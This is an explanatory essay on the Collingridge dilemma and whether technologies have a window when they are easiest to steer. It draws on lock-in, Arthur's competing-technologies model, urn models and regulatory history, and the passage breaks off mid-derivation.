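# Do technologies have identifiable moments when they are easiest to steer?

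## What would a technology's moment of greatest steerability be?

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can change a technology fairly easily early in its life, when they know too little about the harm it will do, but by the time the harm is plain, the technology has spread so widely that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. Many people now say there is a window in which artificial intelligence can be shaped, and the popular idea that technologies have such windows rests on the same two trends: knowledge of the harm grows while change gets harder. By itself, the dilemma only implies that the beginning and the end are both bad times to act. It leaves open whether there is a good time in between, and whether anyone could recognise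 it.

Collingridge's own example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, changes to the design and use of cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the polluted air or the lead in petrol. Today everyone can see those effects, and change is hard. The British parliamentary record from 1908 is consistent with the claim that change was easier then. In Hansard (1908), one member asks the government to warn manufacturers that it will stop registering cars capable of more than twenty miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, complaining about dust and ruined road surfaces, wants it to consider banning from public roads any vehicle whose engine can push it past fifteen. Either rule might not have passed, but members could seriously propose it. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), a report from Australia's learned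 academies, lists the roads, car parks and repair facilities that had grown up around the car and made it hard to displace.

### A working definition

Croy quotes two conditions that Collingridge thought necessary for avoiding a technology's harms: somebody must know about the present or future harm, and there must be a way to change the technology to prevent it. If both are necessary, a lot of one cannot make up for having none of the other, which is a reason to multiply the two rather than add them.

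Suppose a technology could go one of two ways, and one is better. A unit of effort moves its course by an amount M toward whichever option the person acting has picked. M is the technology's malleability. With probability p that person has picked the better option, and the course improves by M. With probability 1 − p they have picked the worse one, and it deteriorates by M. The expected improvement per unit of effort is the technology's steerability, S:

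S = pM − (1 − p)M = M × (2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is foresight. It is 0 for someone who is guessing, 1 for someone who cannot be wrong, and negative for someone whose information is misleading. When it is negative, greater malleability increases the expected harm. With M = 10 and p = 0.45, for example, each unit of effort does one unit of expected harm.

This is a working definition and a crude one. Real choices have more than two options, a wrong turn may cost more than a right one gains, and the formula gives no credit for waiting to learn more. It is still good enough to show what a claim about a "best moment" commits someone to. The figures here are invented:

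| Year | Malleability (M) | Chance of picking the better option (p) | Foresight (2p − 1) | Steerability (S) | S if p stays at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Of the three dates, effort does the most good in year 10, when the technology has already lost 60% of its malleability. Between year 1 and year 10, foresight grows tenfold while malleability shrinks by a factor of 2.5, so steerability rises fourfold. Between year 10 and year 30, foresight a little more than doubles while malleability shrinks by a factor of eight, so steerability falls. In general, steerability rises as long as foresight grows proportionally faster than malleability falls, and it peaks when the two rates match.

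If foresight never improves, the peak in the middle disappears. The earliest date is then the best, as the last column shows, though it is barely better than a coin toss. If instead malleability stayed at 10, steerability would rise from 0.4 to 4 to 9, and it would make sense to wait. So the best moment falls in the middle of a technology's life only if both of Collingridge's trends hold and run at the right relative speeds.

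The date of the peak is also very sensitive to the early figures. If p in year 1 is 0.58 instead of 0.52, year 1 ties with year 10. If it is 0.60, year 1 becomes the peak, at 2.0 against 1.6 for year 10. It is hard to imagine how anyone could establish whether the chance of being right about a one-off choice on a new technology was 52% or 60%, yet that difference moves the best moment by nine years.

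A window is a period in which steerability is well above its level before and after. This is a stronger claim than that steerability has a peak, since almost any curve has a highest point. The hypothetical technology has a window, because 1.6 is about four times the value on either side. If the three values had been 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5, steerability would still have peaked, but there would have been no reason to hurry.

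Whether real technologies are easiest to steer midway through their development depends on how knowledge of their effects arrives. Croy argues that for many technologies, perhaps most, reliable prediction becomes possible gradually, which at least allows for a peak in the middle. Collingridge himself favored choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct instead of relying on such a peak. His critics doubt that control falls as regularly as knowledge grows.

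Explanations of why malleability falls often use the terms path dependence, lock-in and entrenchment. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) defines it mathematically, applying the term to random processes that never become independent of their history. Lock-in is a state in which switching to an alternative has become very costly or unlikely. For example, new railways have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even where their engineers preferred a different one, according to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. Entrenchment is the build-up of equipment, skills, laws and interests that makes a technology costly to change, as car parks and repair shops do for the car. A technology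 can show all of this without anybody having made a mistake because, as David points out, a system may lock in to the best option available, or to one that is exactly as good as the others.

### Steerable by whom, in which feature, toward what end, compared with when

A sentence such as "people could still have steered the car in 1908" doesn't specify who does the steering, which feature of the car they change, what they want from the change, or in which other years steering would supposedly have been harder. Arguments about windows for steering a technology often go wrong because the two sides have made different assumptions about these details.

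Collingridge was imprecise about who does the steering. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma rests on an assumption about power and actors as well as on assumptions about time and knowledge, and they note that he sometimes slips into the passive voice. The omission matters because how malleable a technology is depends on what the actor can do. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, divides control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A carmaker has plenty of technical competence and a legislature has legal authority, while most citizens have a small share of the ability to build political support.

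Actors can differ greatly in their power to steer a technology, as the history of which side of the road people drive on shows. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers settle on left or right through small accidents, such as a dog running into the road. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, reply that in Europe the matter often had little to do with drivers. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it to Belgium, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and beyond. Napoleon could change the direction of traffic in a way that a carter in Brussels probably never could. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, read Collingridge as wanting to give people who are usually excluded from decisions about technology more influence over it, at the expense of incumbent interests.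 A period in which only incumbents can redirect a technology would not serve that purpose.

When a technology is easiest to steer depends as much on which feature is being steered as on who is steering it. Cox's fifteen-mile limit concerned the car's design. Parliament might instead have tried to limit how many cars there were (scale), where people could drive them (use), or whether private persons could own them at all (ownership), and there is no reason to expect these features to become difficult to change at the same speed. Capoccia and Kelemen similarly argue that a period can be critical for a country's party system but not for its type of regime, even though the two are connected. ACOLA describes the car as locked in, yet also reports that sport utility vehicles made up almost a third of new cars bought in Australia in 2013. It would have been roughly right to say that it was too late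 to change Australia's dependence on the car, but the kind of car people bought was still changing.

Steerability also depends on the goal, because p has no meaning without a standard for judging which option is better. When Cox raised his complaint, John Burns, the minister who answered, already accepted that high speed was one cause of dust and road wear. Politicians in 1908 therefore had good foresight about reducing dust, as well as a malleable technology, and acting early may have been best for that goal. But they were guessing about how to keep lead out of city air. Their steerability was high for one goal and close to zero for the other, even though the year and their powers were the same. People may also disagree about the goal. A resident who wants fewer cars and a manufacturer who wants more can face the same malleability and push in opposite directions, and each would see the other's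 success as damage.

Liebert and Schmidt complain that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Capoccia and Kelemen are stricter, defining a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely to affect the outcome than before or afterwards. "Short" is relative to the process that the juncture sets off, so a decade might qualify if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes one year later. Their definition describes a peak in malleability, since it does not require anyone to choose well. David wants economists advising governments to ask whether "now" is the time to act in a specific market, which ties the comparison between times to a particular decision. On a much larger scale, the philosopher William MacAskill defines an influential time by comparing how much good an altruist could do with extra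 resources in different eras.

### Recognising the moment afterwards and at the time

In year 10 of the hypothetical example, an observer who could measure everything would know that steerability had risen from 0.4 to 1.6. They would not know that it was about to fall, and the rise might look like a reason to wait for more. To identify year 10 as the peak, they would need to forecast malleability and foresight in year 30. Foresight is a peculiar thing to forecast, because doing so means estimating how much people will later have learned. In year 30, the observer could identify the peak from the record.

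A score that Capoccia and Kelemen propose for ranking critical junctures has this backward-looking character built in. It can be written as:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is how long the juncture lasted, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Decisions made years in advance that raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 can therefore count for more than decisions made a few hours before the outcome that raise it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first factor is about 0.33 for the earlier decisions and 0.05 for the later ones, and the longer lead time can widen the gap. The score is meant as an aid to thinking, and historians are not expected to calculate it. Still, nobody knows T₁ during a juncture, and P₁ depends on choices that people have yet to make.

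Historians who trace a change back to its origin will miss the periods in which change was possible but people decided against it. Capoccia and Kelemen call these periods near misses and still count them as critical junctures. To find them, a historian has to reconstruct which options people had and seriously considered at the time. A list based only on technologies that changed course would leave out an unknown number of past windows.

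The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even an "ideal chronicler", who knew everything that had happened so far, could not tell which current events historians would one day call significant, because their verdict depends on events still to come. Risi, Sharma and three colleagues tested this in *Predicting history* (2019), using 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. They scored how important each cable seemed at the time from its author's markings, such as its classification and whether it called for high-level attention. They then compared the scores with the choices of official historians, who decades later selected 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%, for the published record of American foreign policy.

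The diplomats could partly recognize which cables historians would later consider important. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution. The top-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring to make the historians' selection, but that is a large gain over a base rate of 0.09%. The diplomats' markings also produced many false alarms. On the cables from 1979, the markings at their best cut-off picked out 17 that the historians also chose and 753 that they did not. A machine-learning model that read the full text, and had trained on the historians' choices from earlier years, did much better, picking out 27 that the historians chose and 173 that they did not. Matthew Connelly, one of the five researchers, spoke to Scientific American of "a kind of narcissism of the present".

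The result suggests that a contemporary's sense that a technology is at a decisive moment is some evidence that it is, but that most such claims will still be false if decisive moments are rare. The analogy is loose, however, because the cables test measured importance, not steerability. Historians will print a cable about the Iranian Revolution whether or not anyone in Washington could have changed the revolution's course.

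## Does control fall as knowledge grows?

Collingridge was right that nobody in 1908 could have predicted lead in petrol, but scientists warned of the danger almost as soon as leaded petrol was introduced in the 1920s. Kovarik's *ETHYL* describes the controversy that broke out in the United States after refinery workers died. General Motors and Standard Oil insisted that the additive was dangerous only in concentrated form. Public health scientists Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale answered that the public was at risk too and that companies should use safer alternatives. The Public Health Service appointed an expert committee, which did not look into the alternatives. Leaded petrol was used for about 100 years, according to Mike Sutton in Chemistry World, and the campaign against it lasted almost as long.

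This history goes against both halves of the dilemma. Scientists knew enough to object while the product was new, and regulators gained control of it only later. American refineries phased down lead in the 1970s and 1980s, when the fuel had been on sale for half a century. One counterexample doesn't refute a tendency, but this one suggests that knowledge and control have separate causes. Hamilton and Henderson had the knowledge in the 1920s but lacked power over the companies.

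### Assumptions about time, knowledge and power

Liebert and Schmidt find three assumptions in Collingridge's dilemma. The one about time is that a technology moves from research to development to the market, so it has an early stage and a late one. Collingridge also presupposes that people can control a technology much more easily during research than once it is on the market. But real innovation is full of accidents and feedback loops, and an old idea can come back in a new form. Croy asks whether the electric car counted as a new technology in 1990. Hardly anyone drove one, yet forecasters could say far more about its effects than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car's. The electric car could have been fairly easy to steer at a time when its effects were also fairly easy to foresee.

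The assumption about knowledge is that people need a factual, preferably quantitative, forecast of consequences. Liebert and Schmidt reply that much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, and that people can assess this purpose before there are any consequences. This works when the purpose is the problem. If engineers design a machine to pick tomatoes with very few workers, nobody needs a model to see that farm workers may lose their jobs. Assessing the purpose helps much less with side effects. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, wanted to stop engines from knocking, and reviewers would have found nothing wrong with that purpose.

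The dilemma also assumes that control comes from outside, from politicians. Researchers and engineers shape a technology from the inside as well, so they can steer it while legislators still know too little to act. How reassuring this is depends on what those insiders want. General Motors, for example, chose lead as a petrol additive when it had more technical control over additives than any legislature did.

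### Why change gets harder

The political theorist Langdon Winner made a stronger claim than Collingridge about falling control. His essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (*Daedalus*, 1980), quoted in Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), argues that people have by far the most latitude the first time they introduce a technique. Their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and the flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes". Collingridge said only that control becomes costly and slow. The end of leaded petrol fits Collingridge's claim but is hard to reconcile with Winner's.

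Winner's essay also discusses the tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. Its high price suited large farms, and the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. The harvester was already widespread when an organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. The researchers had plenty of latitude while they were designing it, but farm workers had little say at that stage. Leach gives Winner's claim as the reason for studying the US Senate's first hearings on AI oversight, in 2023 and 2024, but the study assumes the claim and does not test it.

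The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a mechanism by which control could fall, which he called technological momentum. His *Networks of Power* (1983) follows the electrification of Western countries from 1880 to 1930, and *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains the idea. As an electrical system grows, engineers acquire specialised knowledge that is worth much less outside it. Manufacturers build factories to make its special parts, and investors put in money that they can recover only if the system keeps running. They all then have a reason to defend and extend the system, and each extension brings in more engineers, factories and money. Economists have formal models of a related process, increasing returns, but Hughes's mechanism depends on people protecting what they stand to lose.

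Hughes did not think that momentum made technology unstoppable. According to his American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, small-town councils in Victorian England delayed electrification for many years, and such episodes convinced him that people can tame technology. But the councils acted before the system had much momentum, so their success is what we would expect if control falls over time. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg takes a middle position in *Momentum*, arguing that technology depends on human choices but that people are not free to make whatever they please.

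The Society Pages objects to the word "momentum" because what it describes often results in paralysis. It cites a software engineer who complained that everything new had to build on Windows or other existing products. Waiting a year may not make a stuck system any harder to change, but a system that is still growing will have more defenders by then.

Hughes's evidence comes from an industry with enormous fixed equipment, where one would expect severe hardening. It makes the mechanism credible but is little help in estimating how fast a pesticide or a phone app hardens.

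### What Collingridge proposed

Collingridge treated the dilemma as a problem to be solved, though most people who cite it go no further than stating it. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that error is unavoidable and that nobody can fully justify a decision in advance. Decision theorists usually assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of a choice, but Collingridge thought that people making early choices about a technology could not even list the outcomes. He therefore had little hope of better prediction, and favored making decisions that are easy to correct over trying to find the best moment to act.

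Croy quotes a definition in which a decision is highly corrigible if people can quickly and cheaply discover a mistake and undo its damage, and if that damage is small. The proposal therefore includes continued monitoring for mistakes. Collingridge gave up on improving early foresight and tried instead to keep technologies malleable.

Genus and Stirling list the remedies Collingridge described, one of which is to keep options open by developing several technologies, so that nobody depends on any one of them. A power system with many small plants leaves more choices than one with a few very large plants, though it gives up some economies of scale. Croy objects that every decision closes some options and opens others, and that the number left is always practically infinite. He argues that people want more *desirable* options, which they cannot identify without some prediction.

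Another remedy is to choose technologies that tolerate error, so that foresight matters less. A technology tolerates error if people can find and fix a wrong decision soon, and if the wrong decision turns out almost as well as the right one would have.

Controllability is how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can redirect a technology as a whole, which makes it broader than corrigibility, or how easily people can fix a particular error. Collingridge measured controllability by control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the decision turns out badly.

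In Collingridge's account, technologies become entrenched because they depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. He wanted people to keep scrutinising technologies after they became entrenched, even though this might sometimes mean reversing a deep commitment. He expected experts to hinder that scrutiny. Genus and Stirling mention what he called the Kehoe problem, named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Knowledge of a harm may not grow at all when a few experts dominate a field.

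Finally, he advised against very large units. His warning signs were long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes, the US space shuttle and nuclear power. Such projects may be cheap per unit of output once running, but a mistake in one takes years to correct and costs a great deal.

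#### The hedging circle

A case from chapter 5 of *The Social Control of Technology* combines several of these problems. Electricity planners have to build for a demand they cannot predict. They think a shortage would be more expensive than a surplus, so they forecast generously and build large central power stations. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so demand grows as forecast. Collingridge called this the hedging circle.

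Some invented figures show why the planners' caution looks sensible from the inside. Suppose that demand over the next ten years is equally likely to be 100 units or 120. Each unit of shortage costs 3 a year, and each unit of idle capacity costs 1 a year. The expected cost of being wrong depends on how long it takes to build more plant:

| Time needed to add capacity | Build for 100 | Build for 120 |
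|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 300 | 100 |
| 2 years | 60 | 100 |

If new plant takes ten years to build, a shortage lasts the whole decade, and a planner who builds for 100 faces an expected cost of ½ × 20 × 3 × 10 = 300. Building for 120 is clearly safer. If new plant takes two years, the shortage lasts only two years, the expected cost falls to 60, and building for 100 becomes the better choice. The planner knows the same amount about demand in both cases. Slow technology makes overbuilding prudent, and overbuilding then adds more of the slow technology.

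The circle also interferes with learning. If demand reaches 120 because supply was plentiful, the forecast will look accurate in the records. The planners will see no sign of their mistake, and smaller plants or investment in energy efficiency will still look like a gamble.

#### The price of flexibility

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy argues that this undermines his case. To decide how much to spend on corrigibility, a developer needs some idea of what mistakes will cost, which Collingridge says nobody can have early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, or the goal might be so urgent that a rigid approach is worth the risk, as with the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy would accept a weaker rule that at least some of the options people develop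 should be corrigible.

Collingridge gave a partial answer in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), where he argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. That seems right for ranking designs by flexibility, since a planner can know that a power station takes ten years to build without knowing anything about future demand. But Croy is right that deciding how much to pay for the more flexible design requires some prediction.

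### A much-cited and little-used author

Genus and Stirling reviewed how Collingridge is used in writing on responsible innovation, a research policy movement that the European Union took up in its Horizon 2020 funding programme. They found that writers constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work. Some mention corrigibility, but most leave out the hedging circle, the dogmatism of experts and the problems of scale. This is a judgement from reading the field, not a measurement, but examples are easy to find. Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, cite Collingridge for the dilemma and then propose a "Quantum Risk Simulator", software that would give policymakers constantly updated probability distributions for the risks of quantum computing. They offer it as a thought experiment and warn against a false sense of predictability.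 Still, Collingridge distrusted this way of turning ignorance into probabilities, and the adaptive rules they want are closer to his own remedies than to the dilemma they cite.

The neglect matters because the dilemma on its own encourages people to look for the right moment or a better forecast. Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing*, goes further and objects to treating the dilemma as a problem to be solved at all. He argues that anyone who does so has already begun to think of the future as something to be designed. That objection would count against Collingridge's remedies only if they required a design for the future, but they are mostly ways of coping without one.

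Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge for not explaining how to identify in advance the people a technology will affect, or how those people could gain influence over much more powerful interests. They say he paid too little attention to institutions. They also find his preference for small steps hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for fast and sweeping change. They reply on his behalf that small steps can add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains.

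In 1992 he wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". This raises a further difficulty, because a veto that would have let Hamilton and Henderson's side keep lead out of petrol would also have let the manufacturers block its removal fifty years later.

### How regulators have coped

Edward Parson, a law professor at UCLA, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that there have been many successes in controlling such risks, because knowledge and control vary a good deal from one risk to another. There would be few successes if the dilemma held everywhere.

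New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A novel engine may still emit known pollutants, and regulators can work out where these will go without understanding the engine. Parson thinks that most of the successes in environmental and safety regulation over four decades involved such cases. Control typically lags, and advocates of regulation tend to lose the first round or two. But as a polluting activity grows, persuading people that it needs controlling gets easier, and engineers meanwhile show that controls are feasible. In these cases political support for control rises as the technology spreads, which is the reverse of what the dilemma predicts. Coal power was among the most entrenched technologies, yet Parson cites estimates that air pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people a year in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, a fall of 44% that he attributes to tighter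 controls.

In other cases, strong control makes up for poor knowledge. Nobody can calculate every way an airliner might fail, but the industry has standardised designs, competent operators and layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. Scientific research is even easier to restrain because public agencies fund much of it. In the early 1970s, biologists paused work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and resumed it under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though Parson acknowledges that this may have been luck.

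The dilemma is at its worst when scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use. For example, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons could deplete the ozone layer. By then, an industry had grown up that stood to lose from the finding, which was still open to good-faith dispute. Parson also expects trouble where the harm depends mainly on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones, and where a single name such as "nanotechnology" or "artificial intelligence" covers so many activities that rules are likely to miss the ones they are meant to control.

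The successes Parson describes refute the claim that control always falls as knowledge grows. But he chose his cases to illustrate types, so they cannot show how often the dilemma holds. The successes also involved reducing a harm, which is generally a smaller task than redirecting a technology. For example, regulators made car exhausts cleaner without making cities less dependent on cars.

For the hard cases, Parson proposes that governments regulate earlier, on weaker evidence, with rules they can later tighten, loosen or redirect. This amounts to applying corrigibility to regulation as well as technology. He would also give more authority to technically competent agencies. Collingridge would probably have objected to this, because he thought experts were too optimistic and too close to the large organisations that commission their work.

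### Is the rate of hardening a choice?

How malleable a technology remains is to a considerable extent a matter of design. Unit size, lead time and capital cost all depend partly on design, and two ways of supplying the same electricity can differ greatly in how long a mistake lasts. Suppose that the developers of the hypothetical technology whose steerability peaked in year 10 had paid for a more flexible design, with malleability of 10, 7 and 5 in years 1, 10 and 30 instead of 10, 4 and 0.5. With foresight unchanged, steerability would be 0.4, 2.8 and 4.5 in those years. The peak in year 10 would disappear, and the technology would be easier to steer in year 30 than ever before. A window of steerability that seems inherent to a technology may therefore result from how its developers chose to build it.

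The choice has limits. Engineers will specialise and users will form habits around almost anything that works, so success makes a technology somewhat harder to change. People must also decide how much to spend on flexibility early on, when they know least about what it will be worth. This problem is milder than the original dilemma, because they can tell how long a plant takes to build, and roughly what it would cost to abandon, before they know what harm it will do.

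Competition may be the more serious obstacle. Collingridge thought it narrows the range of options, because rivals race to perfect the same design instead of exploring others. A company that pays for flexibility when its rivals do not may lose customers to them. In such a market, the decision to keep a technology flexible for longer falls in practice to a regulator or to the industry acting together. A new technology often has neither a regulator of its own nor an industry organised enough to agree.

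## Why do early choices become hard to reverse?

Increasing returns can make a technology hard to replace even if nobody defends it in the way Hughes described. A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Each newcomer who chooses the leading technology because it is more attractive makes it slightly more attractive to the next person, and its rival can eventually become unable to catch up.

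The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall worked out that if costs fall as firms grow, one firm will eventually take over the industry. He could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, made the problem tractable by treating who adopts when as a random process. The version he published in 1989 has been cited more than 13,000 times, according to Scott Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

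### Where increasing returns come from

Arthur stresses one source, learning by using. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once engineers had experience with real designs in flight. Later adopters benefit from what engineers learned while earlier adopters were using a worse version.

Network effects arise when a product is more useful to each person because others have it, as with telephones or a railway gauge. Returns to scale arise when producing more lowers the cost of each unit. Arthur imagines road and rail competing for freight, with both getting cheaper per ton-mile as their traffic grows. A well-timed lobbying effort or a new industrial region could give one of them the advantage, so countries that began alike might end up with different transport systems.

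People build equipment, skills and businesses around a technology, and early designers seldom foresee these complementary investments. David points out that neither of the groups behind the Betamax and VHS video formats anticipated the commercial importance of pre-recorded films and rental shops. A choice can therefore become hard to reverse for reasons that nobody could have weighed when making it.

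Expectations matter most for standards, where the benefit of choosing one depends on what other people adopt later. If enough people believe that a standard will win, they adopt it and it wins, even if the belief had little basis. Expectations are probably the easiest source of lock-in to reverse, since a credible announcement can change them in a week, whereas a rival aircraft can need twenty years to build up flying experience.

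Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers run out of good dam sites, so other ways of generating electricity can compete.

### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, when their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them are R-adopters, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-adopters, who naturally prefer B. Both types also get an extra payoff for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose. An observer knows all of this except the order in which the two types will arrive.

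With invented figures, the payoffs might be:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | 60 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 41 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S-adopter | 41 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 60 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first, R-adopters choose A and S-adopters choose B. But an S-adopter does better with A once 41 + 2*n*<sub>A</sub> exceeds 60 + 2*n*<sub>B</sub>, where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier adopters of each technology. That happens when A leads by more than 9.5, which means at least ten adopters. From then on both types choose A, and its lead can only grow. Likewise, B wins if it gets ten ahead. In general, a group switches when the other technology's lead exceeds the strength of the group's natural preference divided by the payoff that each earlier adopter adds.

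Until one side is ten ahead, each R-adopter raises A's lead by one and each S-adopter lowers it by one, so the lead follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats these ten-adopter leads as absorbing barriers, which the walk never leaves once it reaches them. The walk is certain to reach one eventually, so one technology will take the market, but even someone who knows every payoff cannot predict which.

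The malleability of this market in Arthur's model follows from the standard result for a gambler's chances. If A leads by *d*, its chance of winning is (*d* + 10)/20, which is 50% when the two are level and 95% when A is nine ahead. One extra adopter of A raises that chance by five percentage points, whatever the lead and however many people have already chosen. Malleability therefore stays constant until either technology's lead crosses a threshold, after which an extra adopter changes nothing.

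The point at which a market locks in varies a great deal. Markets with these figures lock in after 100 adopters on average, but about a third lock in within the first 50, and about a tenth are still open after 200.

Once A has won, each new adopter makes the result harder to reverse. When A is ten ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 would bring an S-adopter back to B. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy would have to be just over 181. This is why Arthur thinks small taxes and subsidies become ineffective after lock-in. He concludes that with increasing returns "timing becomes all-important", whereas with diminishing returns it matters little because the market returns to the same shares.

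The winner need not be the better technology. Suppose that all adopters have the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and 1 more to each later one, while B starts at 5 and gains 3 with each adoption. Everyone sensibly chooses A, and the eleventh adopter gets 20. If everyone had chosen B, the eleventh would have got 35. Two people willing to lose a little by adopting B first would have been enough to make B the better choice for everyone after them, but the market doesn't reward them for doing so. Arthur considered giving such pioneers a right to compensation from later users. He saw that a narrow right would be easy to evade, while a broad one, such as a right over all steam engines, would stop others from exploring the technology.

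These results depend on the strong assumptions that adopters cannot wait, nobody owns a technology or sets its price strategically, and payoffs keep rising forever. Arthur notes that if the gains from learning level off, both technologies may survive. Weaker feedback also delays lock-in. Halving the payoff that each earlier adopter adds, from 2 to 1, doubles the lead needed for lock-in and quadruples the average wait, to 400 adopters. In the simulations in *Competing Technologies* (2010), every run locked in at the original feedback strength, but many runs of 10,000 adopters did not when the feedback was halved. Historical evidence is needed to show how often real markets behave like this.

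Page argues in *Path Dependence* that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter in the long run. If two competing technologies both have increasing returns but one gains much faster, it may win whatever happens early on, in which case people would have no early influence to lose. Even without increasing returns, a choice that uses up limited space or money can shape the future by excluding the alternatives.

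Lock-in can also end, so a technology may be easy to steer more than once. David describes lock-in as entry into a state that a system cannot leave without an outside shock. In the 1950s, for example, the arrival of microwave transmission undermined the regulation of the American telephone industry and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T.

### Lock-in under a perfect planner

In *Tortoises and hares* (1991), the economist Robin Cowan examined whether the bad outcomes in Arthur's model come from short-sighted adopters, and whether a competent central planner would avoid them. He used a classic probability problem called the many-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull wins or loses money, and also reveals something about that machine. In Cowan's version, the machines are technologies, and a planner decides which one to adopt next.

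The mathematician John Gittins had already found the best strategy for problems of this kind. The planner gives each technology a score that combines its expected payoff with the value of learning more about it, and always adopts the one with the highest score. A technology's score changes only when someone uses it. If one technology's score stays above the rest from some point on, the planner never tries the others again and never learns whether one of them was better.

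A simplified example, which leaves out improvement through use, shows how often a planner could abandon the better technology. Technology B is known to succeed half the time. Technology A succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and at the start both are equally likely. If the planner values a success 1% less for each trial it has to wait, the best policy is to try A until its failures outnumber its successes by six, and to use B from then on. If A is the better technology, the planner will still abandon it with probability (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. A less patient planner, who discounts by 10% per trial, should switch when A's failures are two ahead, and will abandon a better A 44% of the time.

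Neither planner has made a mistake. When the patient planner gives up, the chance that A is better, given the evidence, is only 8%. Lock-in to a worse technology therefore doesn't prove that anybody chose badly.

The example also complicates the idea that knowledge grows with time. Foresight requires knowing about both the chosen technology and the alternative, but people learn about the one they use. By the time a technology is entrenched, they may know its harms in detail and still have little idea whether the abandoned alternative would have been better.

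### How influence fades in an urn

In Arthur's model, malleability disappears suddenly. People who say that early effort counts most usually have a gradual decline in mind. The simplest model of such a decline is the Pólya urn, which contains red and blue balls representing adopters of two technologies. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. In effect, each newcomer copies a randomly chosen earlier adopter.

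The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* blue ones, the final share of red follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the expected final share always equals the current share.

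Now suppose that the urn holds N balls, half of each colour, and somebody adds a red one. The share of red, and with it the expected final share, rises by

(N/2 + 1)/(N + 1) − 1/2 = 1/(2(N + 1))

This falls from 0.167 when N is 2 to 0.024 when N is 20 and 0.0025 when N is 200. The best time to act would be at the start if malleability were the only consideration.

Strictly speaking, the urn is not path dependent, because the order of the draws makes no difference. As Page points out, three reds followed by a blue leave it in the same state as a blue followed by three reds. An early addition has more effect because the urn holds fewer balls then, so each new one makes up a larger share.

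### Adding foresight

To get from malleability to steerability, we need to say how foresight grows. Suppose it equals N/(N + K), where K is the number of adopters at which foresight reaches one half, or a 75% chance of picking the better option. Steerability is then

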